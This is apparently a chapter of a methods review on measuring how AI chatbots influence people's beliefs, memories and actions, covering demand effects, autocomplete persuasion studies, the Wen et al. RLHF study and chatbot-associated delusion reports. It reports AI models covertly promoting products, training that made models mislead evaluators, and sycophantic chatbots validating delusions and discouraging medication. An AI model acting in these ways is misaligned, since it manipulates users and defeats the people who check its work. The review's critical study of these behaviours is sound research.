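A cover story gives participants a false or incomplete account of the study's purpose. In one experiment that Mummolo and Peterson cite, researchers told participants that a study of racial attitudes was about "people and places in the news". Mummolo and Peterson suspect that cover stories are often unnecessary online, since revealing the true hypothesis changed so little. Cover stories can also fail because participants know that psychologists use them. A cover story can also change how closely people pay attention, as the photo-filter story may have done in the edited-picture experiment.

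After an experiment, many researchers ask participants what they thought it was about. Orne warned that this can produce a "pact of ignorance". Participants know that guessing correctly might spoil their data, and the researcher doesn't want to lose it, so both accept "I don't know". He recommended that an interviewer who hasn't seen the participants' earlier answers start with an open question and encourage them to guess.

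*Thought probes during prospective memory encoding* uses a standard scale instead. Participants rate statements such as "I had a good idea about what the hypotheses were", and an average below 4 out of 7 counts as evidence against demand. But people can feel unsure and still guess correctly, and a low average can hide a minority who knew the hypotheses.

Even a correct guess is hard to interpret. *A fragile effect* reports an experiment in which imagining the future was meant to make people more patient about money. Of its 82 participants, 15% named the prediction, and 12% both named it and behaved as predicted. The paper concludes that demand is an unlikely explanation because so few people did both. The low percentages do limit how much conscious compliance could have contributed, but about ten of the twelve people who guessed correctly showed the effect. To judge whether guessing mattered,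 we need to know how many of the other 70 also showed it. People may also infer the hypothesis from their own behaviour, as when someone notices that their rating has moved and concludes that the study was about changing minds.

Mummolo and Peterson avoided this last problem by using people's guesses about the hypothesis of one experiment to predict their behaviour in the next. In the second experiment, the treatment effect was six percentage points larger (standard error four) among people who had guessed the first hypothesis correctly. Even if demand effects caused the whole difference, they would have inflated the average effect by only two or three points.

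Orne also suggested describing the procedure to people who do not go through it and asking them to answer as if they had. Researchers could describe a chatbot conversation and ask people what rating they would give afterwards. If their ratings matched those of the real participants, demand could explain the result, but they might also have accurately predicted how persuasive the arguments would be. A mismatch would be more informative, because it would suggest that the real participants had not simply given the obvious answer.

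### Paying for accuracy

Participants who are paid for correct answers lose money if they give a false one to be helpful. Mummolo and Peterson cite a study in which small bonuses for correct answers halved the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions about politics. Much of that gap therefore probably came from people expressing loyalty or not trying very hard, rather than from firm beliefs.

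In the stop-sign experiment, a bonus for a correct answer would give people who remember the stop sign a reason to say so. It would not change the answers of people who trust the summary or people who now remember a yield sign, so it can reduce compliance but cannot separate those two groups. A bonus also doesn't help with opinions that have no correct answer.

Using real money does not reliably remove demand effects either. de Quidt and colleagues found that people responded to hints about as much when choosing with real money as when making hypothetical choices, although the stakes were low. In the key-pressing task, strong hints had about 3.5 times as much effect on people who were not paid for their effort as on people who were, but weak hints did not show this pattern.

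### Another survey or another interviewer

A follow-up survey that seems unrelated to the experiment removes several cues about which answer is wanted. The question about facial recognition might appear a week later in a different organisation's survey, among questions on transport and housing. Participants who had only been trying to help the first team would have little reason to repeat their answer. The control group must take the same survey. A smaller effect in the follow-up does not prove that the rest of the original effect came from participants giving the answer they thought was wanted, since real persuasion also fades. To separate these explanations, researchers could have everyone answer on the same day, randomly assigning them to either the original survey or the apparently unrelated one.

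Changing the interviewer can help when social pressure is the problem. In the Irish mall study, the interviewers who had encouraged people to remember also asked them at the end whether they did. A different interviewer might have heard "no" more often. de Quidt and colleagues cite experiments in Sierra Leone in which the presence of a white foreigner changed how much people gave away. A name on a form exerts much less pressure than a person in the room, and in an online study that Mummolo and Peterson cite, changing the researcher's apparent race and gender on the consent form made no discernible difference.

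### Warnings before the test

Researchers can test how many wrong answers people are willing to give up by warning them, just before the test, that the text contained errors and that they should answer only from what they saw. In the earlier memory experiments, such warnings reduced the misinformation effect.

The errors that remain after the warning are better evidence of a change in memory, but results from a two-choice test can be misleading. Suppose a participant remembers only that the summary mentioned a yield sign. After learning that the summary contained errors, they may infer that the video showed the other sign and correctly choose "stop", although they still don't remember seeing it. If enough people do this, the warning will seem to have restored memories that they never had. Adding a no-entry sign as a third option would make this inference less useful, and asking participants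 where each sign appeared would help identify those who relied on it.

Warnings can also create demand for a particular answer. In the political persuasion studies that warned people about AI, the warning made clear that resisting the chatbot was the sensible response. If warned participants change their views less, they may have judged the arguments more critically, or they may just have wanted to look hard to fool. Researchers could test this by warning people about the AI while telling them, truthfully, that some of its arguments are sound and that the study is about recognising which. Critical readers should still be persuaded by the sound arguments, whereas people who only want to seem resistant should reject sound and unsound arguments alike.

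### Complying with the AI or with the researchers

Demand effects are usually a nuisance because the experimenter will be absent in ordinary life, but an AI that people want to please, or are reluctant to contradict, will still be there. De Quidt and colleagues note that an experimenter sometimes stands in for a real authority, such as an employer, and that the study should then measure the response to that authority too. Witnesses who agree with a police chatbot in an experiment because it claims to have records may do the same in a police station.

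To separate the two kinds of compliance, researchers can vary who seems to want an answer and who will see it. Suppose a chatbot tells witnesses that the robbers came by car, and each witness is randomly assigned to one of three ways of answering:

| Who receives the answer | Say they saw a car |
|---|---|
| The chatbot | 40% |
| The researchers, on a form the chatbot cannot see | 30% |
| A different team, in a survey that seems unrelated | 27% |

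If, in the unrelated survey, 12% of comparable people who had never heard about a car also say they saw one, the total effect in front of the chatbot is 28 percentage points. Ten of these points disappear when the chatbot can't see the answer, which suggests compliance with the AI. Another three disappear when the original researchers can't see it either. The remaining 15 come from altered memories, reliance on what the chatbot said, or a wish to be consistent with an answer already given in the conversation.

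The three-point step measures only the pressure of answering to the original team. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) distinguishes such social pressure from demand created by cues in the task. There, an experimenter watched over a video call as participants used an AI's advice, because a written message would not have convinced them that a person was observing. To measure the effect of task cues as well, researchers can combine the chatbot's claim with the deliberate hints described above. The chatbot would tell half of the witnesses that there was a car and the other half that there was none. Within each half, the researchers would hint to some witnesses that they expected mostly "yes" answers and to the rest that they expected mostly "no" answers.

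Whether to include the ten points in the headline figure depends on the claim. A police force should include them because a false statement goes into the file regardless of what the witness remembers, but a researcher who claims that the chatbot implanted memories should leave them out.

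## What people say about being influenced, and what they do

People who answer honestly and aren't trying to please the researchers can still be wrong about themselves. In studies of AI influence, participants may say "I remember this", "I am confident" or "the AI influenced me". Some of these things are easier for people to know about themselves than others, but researchers often treat all three statements as the same kind of evidence.

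Someone who says "I remember this" is describing an experience that only they have, but the event may not have happened. People also differ in what they are willing to call remembering, which helps explain why only 14% of the Irish mall participants claimed a memory while coders judged that 35% had one. Someone who says "I am confident" is describing how sure they feel. Their confidence is evidence of accuracy only if people feel surer when they are right, and researchers have to check that for each task.

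When participants say that an AI influenced them, they are claiming that they would have held a different opinion without it. Nobody can observe that other opinion, so participants have to infer the influence from clues, such as a slanted argument or the feeling of having changed their mind. Random assignment lets researchers measure the average influence on a group, but not on any one person.

### Writing suggestions that few people call biased

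Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, running on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its words by pressing a key. Hidden instructions made it argue to one group that social media is good and to another that it is bad.

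In a survey after the task, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Yet only 10% of people whose views matched the assistant's suggestions, and 30% of those whose views the suggestions contradicted, noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced. When asked whether the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking, 34% of the first group and about 20% of the second agreed.

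Independent judges found that 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side, so the participants who called the suggestions balanced were mostly wrong. Their answers about whether the assistant influenced them can't be checked in the same way. The average shift of 0.22 standard deviations could come from a small change in everyone, or from a change of about 0.8 in only the quarter or so who said the assistant had affected them. In the second case, everyone who denied being influenced was right. The survey is therefore good evidence that people missed the slant, but weaker evidence that they missed its effect on them.

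People may miss a change in their opinion because their memory of what they used to think has changed too. At the end of the study, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had thought before the task, and the assistants had shifted these recollections by 14% of a standard deviation. Participants who compared their present opinion with their remembered one would have underestimated the change.

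Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those whose AI assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and moved less. This suggests that the autocomplete did more than supply information, although it also reached people while they were forming a view.

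The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. These people chose to reject the suggestions, which could bias a comparison with the control group. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same happened here, those who rejected everything started out further from the AI's position than the control group, and the comparison understates the effect on them.

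In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking, then wrote about one of them weeks later. The opinions of people with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's did not. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

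The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards. Mor Naaman, a member of the team, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". But the participants were divided between several groups, so the experiment could have missed a modest reduction in the bias's influence. People can also reasonably find an argument convincing while knowing that its source is biased, so a warning that leaves opinions unchanged has not necessarily failed.

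### Remembering what the AI contributed

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how influence of this kind could go unnoticed. Writers develop a suggested idea in their own tone and with their own experiences, so the AI's framing becomes part of reasoning that feels like theirs. The study could not establish cause and effect, but its explanation fits the source-memory experiment in *The AI Memory Gap*, where people were most likely to forget that an idea had come from an AI when they had written it up themselves.

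The 184 participants thought of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw their sentences again, mixed with others they had never seen. For each solution they remembered working on, they said whether they had used AI for the idea and for the sentence, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

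| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 85 |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 80 |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 79 |

Random guessing would give 50%, so people who scored 37.7% were relying on a misleading clue. That clue was most likely the sentence, because the test did not show the idea separately. Someone who recognised their own writing would naturally assume the idea was theirs too.

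The paper's model of remembering and guessing, a multinomial processing tree, divides each answer into steps and estimates the probability of each. A participant first has to recognise the solution. They then remember the idea's source with probability *s*. If they don't, they guess "AI" with probability *g*. Among recognised solutions, the share of correct answers should be:

- for ideas from the AI: s + (1 − s)g
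- for the participant's own ideas: s + (1 − s)(1 − g)

The estimates for ideas are s = 0.39 and g = 0.43, so people remembered the source only about 40% of the time. These values predict 65% correct for AI ideas and 74% for people's own, which is far from the range in the table. The model uses one guessing rate for all ideas, but people probably guessed differently depending on who wrote the sentence.

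The table allows a rough correction. Suppose that people remember the source of their own ideas and of AI ideas equally well, and that their guesses depend only on the sentence. For sentences they wrote themselves, adding the two formulas gives 1 + s, so:

- s = 0.924 + 0.377 − 1 = 0.30
- share of guesses that are "my own" = (0.924 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.89

Of 100 ideas that people had and wrote up themselves, they would remember the source of 30 and guess another 62 correctly. By the same calculation, they would remember the source of 43% of sentences written with AI. On these assumptions, the 92.4% comes mostly from people who guessed "mine" and happened to be right, and memory was no better when they worked without AI. People may remember their own ideas better, which would change the split between remembering and guessing. But the fall from 92.4% to 37.7% is a poor measure of how much the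 AI harmed their memory.

Participants' confidence did not help identify their errors, since it stayed between 79 and 85 while accuracy ranged from 38% to 92%. When one part of a solution came from the AI and the other from the participant, people were about as confident in their wrong answers about the idea as in their right ones. Claims to remember a solution also need to be compared with a baseline, because participants said they had worked on 27% of the solutions they had never seen.

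People who only read AI text may not store its source at all. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements on mocked-up pages from six websites. Three sites carried AI-written content, like ChatGPT, and three carried human-written content, like Wikipedia. In a surprise test, participants had to say which site each statement came from, or that it was new.

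Someone who forgets the site but remembers that it was an AI should pick another AI site more often than a human site. A model similar to the one above uses this pattern to estimate the probability that people remember the type of source. The estimate was 0.00 for AI sites and 0.12 for human ones, although people recognised the statements well. They hardly ever remembered the individual sites either, so they had probably paid little attention to sources. The estimates are also too imprecise to show that people remember AI sources worse than human ones.

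These errors can badly distort surveys that ask people what an AI contributed to their work. Suppose two writers each have 50 ideas of their own and get 50 from an AI, then one writes everything up alone and the other uses AI for all the sentences. With the accuracies in the table, a survey a week later would record that 23% of the first writer's ideas and 58% of the second's came from the AI, when the true figure is 50% for both. Journals and courts have the same problem when they ask authors to declare their AI use long after they wrote a text. Saved drafts and prompts are a better record of where the words came from.

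### Choices, donations and signatures

Measuring behaviour has an advantage over these reports, because participants don't need to know what influenced them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue. The researchers had randomly designated one in five titles as "sponsored". Of the people using a search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them.

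Only 22.3% of the people who used this chatbot said they had noticed any bias. The published figures imply that about 12% of the search group said the same, although the ranking had no detectable effect on their choices. The chatbot raised sponsored choices by 39 percentage points but reports of bias by only about 10. People who did report bias usually named the right books, so their reports were informative, but the lack of a report was not evidence that the chatbot was unbiased.

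The choice may not have mattered much to participants, though. In every group, more than 60% swapped their book for a dollar, so most valued it at less than that, and people are probably easier to steer when little depends on the outcome. Salvi and colleagues, however, argue that persuasion must have created real interest, because people in the persuasion groups kept their books about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people in the persuasion groups who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

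In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) let 2,888 people donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a text conversation. Those who had talked to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated. Those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. The headline claim that the AI was over three times as effective is uncertain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is more certain (95% confidence interval: 11.3 to 18.1 pence).

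The money was real, so this is better evidence about giving than people's answers to a question about generosity would be. But it was a small windfall, and participants decided what to do with it minutes after the appeal. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants donated. The first donation therefore measured an immediate response, and gives no reason to think the AI made anyone more generous in the long term.

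Participants' accounts of the conversation were less useful. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, but people rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques in the questionnaire. The gap was largest for helping them plan how they would act. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced, which would make them a poor guide to how the AI persuaded people.

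People's actions can also change without a matching change in belief. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised signing by 19.7 percentage points but support for the petition by only 0.15 standard deviations. If support follows a normal distribution, a shift of that size moves at most about 6% of people past any given level of support. In the Google DeepMind studies, by contrast, ratings changed more than actions.

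This is probably because many of the signatories already agreed. The effects on signing were concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the effects on attitudes among those who did not. An AI can therefore get people to act without changing their minds, and a researcher who used signatures to measure belief would overestimate how many people it had convinced.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between a conversation style's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing (0.05 across 15 conditions and 0.18 across eight strategies). This is weak evidence, because with so few points the second correlation is compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.8. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. People's reports of how much they had learned tracked the effects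 on attitudes but not those on signing.

Convenience can have the same effect as mobilisation. In the social media experiment, the assistants shifted the opinions in people's posts by about 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice the shift in the opinions they gave in the survey. The difference was largest among people who finished quickly. Some of them probably accepted a suggestion to save typing, so their posts overstated what they had come to believe. People who read the posts still see the published opinion, whether or not the writer believes it.

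### Decisions with a right answer

Tasks with a correct answer show whether an AI helped people or misled them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to check a computer program. They did not know whether the model had written it before or after RLHF.

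| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | Predicted approval by evaluators of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a text | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training hardly improved the answers but made the wrong ones more convincing. The share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, and the evaluators' error rate rose by 14.4. The programs were about as good as before, so nearly all of the additional approvals went to programs that did not work. The evaluators spent at least as long on the programs as before, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

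An evaluator who cannot find the relevant passage in three minutes may take the model's word without firmly believing it. The decision is still the right outcome to measure for anyone who relies on such checks, because a faulty program gets through whether the evaluator was convinced or ran out of time. The models were small by current standards, and more time or better tools might have reduced the errors.

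Wen and colleagues also recorded confidence, but their payments make it hard to interpret. For programs, a correct decision earned $9 if the evaluator claimed to be certain and $4 if they claimed 75% confidence. A wrong one earned $1 or $2. If *p* is the probability that the decision is right, the average payment is:

- for claiming certainty: 9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p
- for claiming 75% confidence: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

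Claiming certainty pays more whenever *p* is above one in six. Evaluators could always choose the side they thought more likely, so they would have earned most by claiming certainty every time. According to the paper, the confidence figures are not true probabilities. Researchers can encourage people to state honest probabilities by paying an amount proportional to 1 − (c − x)², where *c* is the stated probability of being right and *x* is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. People then earn most, on average, by stating the probability they believe.

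Another useful design is to record people's own answers before showing them an AI's. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether 12 faces looked more happy or more sad overall, saw an AI's answer and could then change theirs. They changed their answers 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. The 0.3% is slightly too low as a baseline, because an AI that agrees also gives people a reason to keep their answer. A fairer baseline would be how often people change their answers when offered a second chance without any AI.

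People who change an answer to match an AI's may only be deferring to it, in which case the effect ends when the AI is gone. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments that can detect a more lasting effect, because people classified images with the help of a biased AI and then did the same task alone. People who keep making the AI's particular mistakes when working alone have learned something false from it.

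*Warning people about the risk of AI error* applied this kind of test to warnings. In two experiments, people who knew that the AI made errors followed fewer of its wrong recommendations, unlike the warned writers in the autocomplete experiment. They could check each recommendation against the image, whereas an essay on fracking has no correct answer. In a third experiment, the warning did little to stop people from following the AI's wrong suggestions while it was helping them. But they repeated its mistakes less often when they later worked alone, an effect that a study of only the assisted decisions would have missed.

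## Conversation logs and case reports: judging influence without a comparison group

Researchers studying how everyday chatbot use affects beliefs have to rely on stored conversations and on reports from users, relatives and doctors, because nobody randomly assigns people to the chatbots they use at home. This evidence covers harms that no experimenter could ethically cause, such as a hospital admission after months of conversation. But it has no baseline, so it rarely shows what the same people would have believed without the chatbot.

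### How a model rates 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain are Anthropic researchers. The team was interested in "disempowerment", which means having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgments that are not really one's own, or acting against one's values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the team mostly rated a conversation's potential to have these effects:

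| Potential for | None | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI gives accurate information | It lets minor errors pass | It validates questionable beliefs | It confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information |
| Value judgment distortion | The AI helps users clarify their own values | Users occasionally ask for its opinion | Users regularly ask it what is right or wrong | Users systematically hand moral judgments to it |
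| Action distortion | Users make their own decisions | They ask for advice on minor ones | They regularly delegate significant ones | They delegate many decisions across their lives |

The team also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make these effects more likely, including vulnerability, such as being in a crisis, and emotional attachment to the AI.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 on each scale. If it rated the potential for distortion as moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the distortion had actually happened.

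Opus 4.5 classified 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential for reality distortion. The rate depends heavily on the severity threshold. Sharma and colleagues analysed 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential, about 0.48% of the sample and six times the severe rate. The rate also varies by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

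### Potential distortion and observed distortion

The 0.076% figure is based on features of transcripts and doesn't measure changes in anyone's beliefs. In one of the rating instructions' examples of severe potential, a user wants to invest their life savings because they think the phases of the moon predict the price of Bitcoin, and the AI replies that this could be "a genuine edge". The user may have been just as certain before the conversation, or may never have invested the money. The instructions exclude role-play and take account of whether users push back, but the model's only evidence about users is what they type.

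Some of the beliefs may be true. Under the instructions, a confident claim about what an absent person thinks or feels, such as "She definitely wants you", counts as potential reality distortion, and other people's mental states were the most common subject of such distortion. The AI has no good basis for such a claim, but it could be right by luck.

News reports can easily lose the distinction. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* states that the researchers found "signs of reality distortion in 1 in 1,300 chats" but omits the word "potential".

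Sharma and colleagues separately report how often distortion was "actualized". Opus 4.5 flagged signs that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, roughly a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion. Some users wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Signs of actualized action distortion, such as regret over sending a message the AI had drafted, appeared in 0.018% of conversations.

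These rates are closer to what a reader wants to know, but there is still no measurement of what people believed before the conversation. Someone who was already convinced that the police were watching them may thank the AI for agreeing and then act on that belief.

Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actualized distortion are probably too low, because people who regret following an AI's advice may never return to tell it. This is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false alarms and beliefs that predate the conversation push the rates up, so the rates are not a true lower bound. The classifier for actualized distortion of value judgments found no cases, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because the researchers had no confirmed examples to test it on.

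### Why rare events produce so many false alarms

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 truly distorts someone's beliefs. A classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 conversations, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly affected | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not affected | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

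Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged conversations, about 8%, are real cases. A researcher who reported the share of conversations that were flagged would give a rate of 1.09%, almost 11 times the true rate.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a standard correction. Let *θ* be the true rate, *p* the share of conversations that the model flags, *q₁* the share of real cases it flags and *q₀* the share of other conversations it correctly leaves alone. Then:

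p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.001, the true rate. But the correction works for rare events only if researchers know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If they had estimated it at 1.1% instead of 1%, the formula would return a rate below zero.

Sharma and colleagues' validation was much too small for this. One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, and Opus 4.5 chose the same level for 74% of the 350 ratings. It was within one level for 96%, but random ratings would be within one level 62.5% of the time if the person had used the four levels equally often. Agreement within one level also counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match, although the headline rate depends on the difference between them. Even if all 50 conversations had been harmless and the model had flagged none of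 them, the false-alarm rate could still have been nearly 6%.

The published rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus 4.5 had wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, that alone would account for about 1,100 of them. It is unlikely that nearly all the severe ratings were wrong, because the summaries of those conversations describe elaborate persecution stories and claims to be a prophet or God. But a model wrote the summaries too, and Sharma and colleagues found that they did not always match the transcripts. The screening can also miss cases. In a test on other conversations, it removed about 12% of those that Opus 4.5 would have rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion.

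Having people read everything a model flags removes false alarms, but it cannot find the cases the model missed. Anthropic's privacy rules prevented such a review, but Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, did one for two sensitive categories in logs that users had shared. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages that a model had flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used human review to correct a model's labels for UK police logs, and the estimated rate fell for all four kinds of vulnerability.

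### Conversations and people

A rate per conversation does not show how many people are affected, because one person can have many conversations. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they could not follow a belief from one to the next. This gap is serious if users drift towards delusions over days or weeks, as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which is about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. But *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that the estimate does not show whether these people had psychosis or delusions associated with AI. Many may have been ill before they used ChatGPT. The estimate also came from automated analysis, and if that analysis wrongly flagged 0.07% of users who had no symptoms, those errors alone would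 account for the whole figure.

Researchers also need to know how people entered a sample. To study trends, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This rise may reflect changes in Claude or in the people who rate it. For example, if models improve and users have fewer technical failures to complain about, personal conversations will make up more of the rated sample.

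### Reports from people who were harmed

Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A model classed 15.5% of the users' messages as delusional and more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. The researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusion, so these rates do not apply to ordinary users. The six kinds of sycophancy included summarising what the user had just said, which chatbots often do in harmless conversations. Without logs from people who came to no harm, we can't tell whether a rate above 70% is unusual.

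The logs show the order of events, but that doesn't establish cause. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after messages that expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Moore and colleagues accept that romance may have kept people talking, but also that people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to become romantic.

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) examined 185 written reports, about half from users and half from people close to them. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 of the reports (55%), although their initial agreement was only moderate. In 50 of the 102, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Four relatives or friends described a suicide.

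The questions probably affected some of these results. On their form, relatives and friends answered a question about whether the person had said that the AI was conscious, alive or a real person, and belief in AI consciousness was the most common delusional theme. Reported harms clustered in mid-2025, soon after OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic version of its GPT-4o model. This timing is consistent with the model causing harm, but chatbot use was also growing, and the form opened that August, when people would have remembered recent events best. Morrin and colleagues describe their results as "preliminary signal detection" rather than evidence of prevalence or cause.

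These studies are not independent. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected all 185 reports and supplied some of the 19 logs. It is also the source of the "almost 300 cases" cited in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). Adding the three numbers could count the same people more than once.

### What clinicians have documented

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), the most detailed case report, describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. After taking psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, he slept for about five hours in six nights and came to believe that his brain had been perfected. He talked at length with ChatGPT and later gave the doctors a transcript, which contains some sensible advice about sleep and not leaving his job. But when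 he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, one reply was "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next". ChatGPT also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and he cited this advice when he refused the drug.

Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness and call the chatbot's contribution "speculative". His recovery doesn't show whether the chatbot contributed, because the hospital restricted his chatbot use while he was also getting medication, sleep and time away from drugs. His refusal of medication is better evidence that the chatbot influenced him, since he named it as a reason. But people in a manic state often refuse treatment without a chatbot's influence.

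In other cases, the delusions came before the chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot after six weeks of treatment had brought little improvement. The chatbot cannot have started his psychosis, although it may have prolonged it. His withdrawal into the conversations may itself have been a symptom.

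*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Some of the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She then developed delusions of grandeur and heard voices. But she also arrived at hospital with a fever, confusion and a week of total insomnia, so her doctors had to consider a physical illness too.

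Reviews can make this evidence look larger than it is. Augustin (2025) writes in *KI-assoziierte Psychose* that American media reports confirm an earlier hypothesis that AI could strengthen delusions. But journalists choose striking stories and usually cannot examine the patient. The numbered "cases" in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* include an expert commentary and a literature review, so not every case is a patient.

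Searching medical records avoids some of these problems. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at an American medical centre, from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. For 17 of them, this was their first psychotic episode, but the researchers judged that a chatbot had triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. In 18 cases, they thought it had amplified existing symptoms.

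The true number could be higher, because a case appears in the records only if a clinician asked about chatbots and wrote down the answer. It could also be lower, because the researchers inferred from the notes that the chatbot had made matters worse. Bergson and colleagues write that their rate "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, but the two need not match even if both are correct, because theirs is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of users in a single week.

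### Two readings of the same cases

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* uses a mathematical model to argue that a chatbot that keeps agreeing can lead even a perfectly rational user into false certainty. The transcripts contain plenty of such agreement. Such a model can show that the process is possible, but not how often it happens or whether it explains a particular patient's illness.

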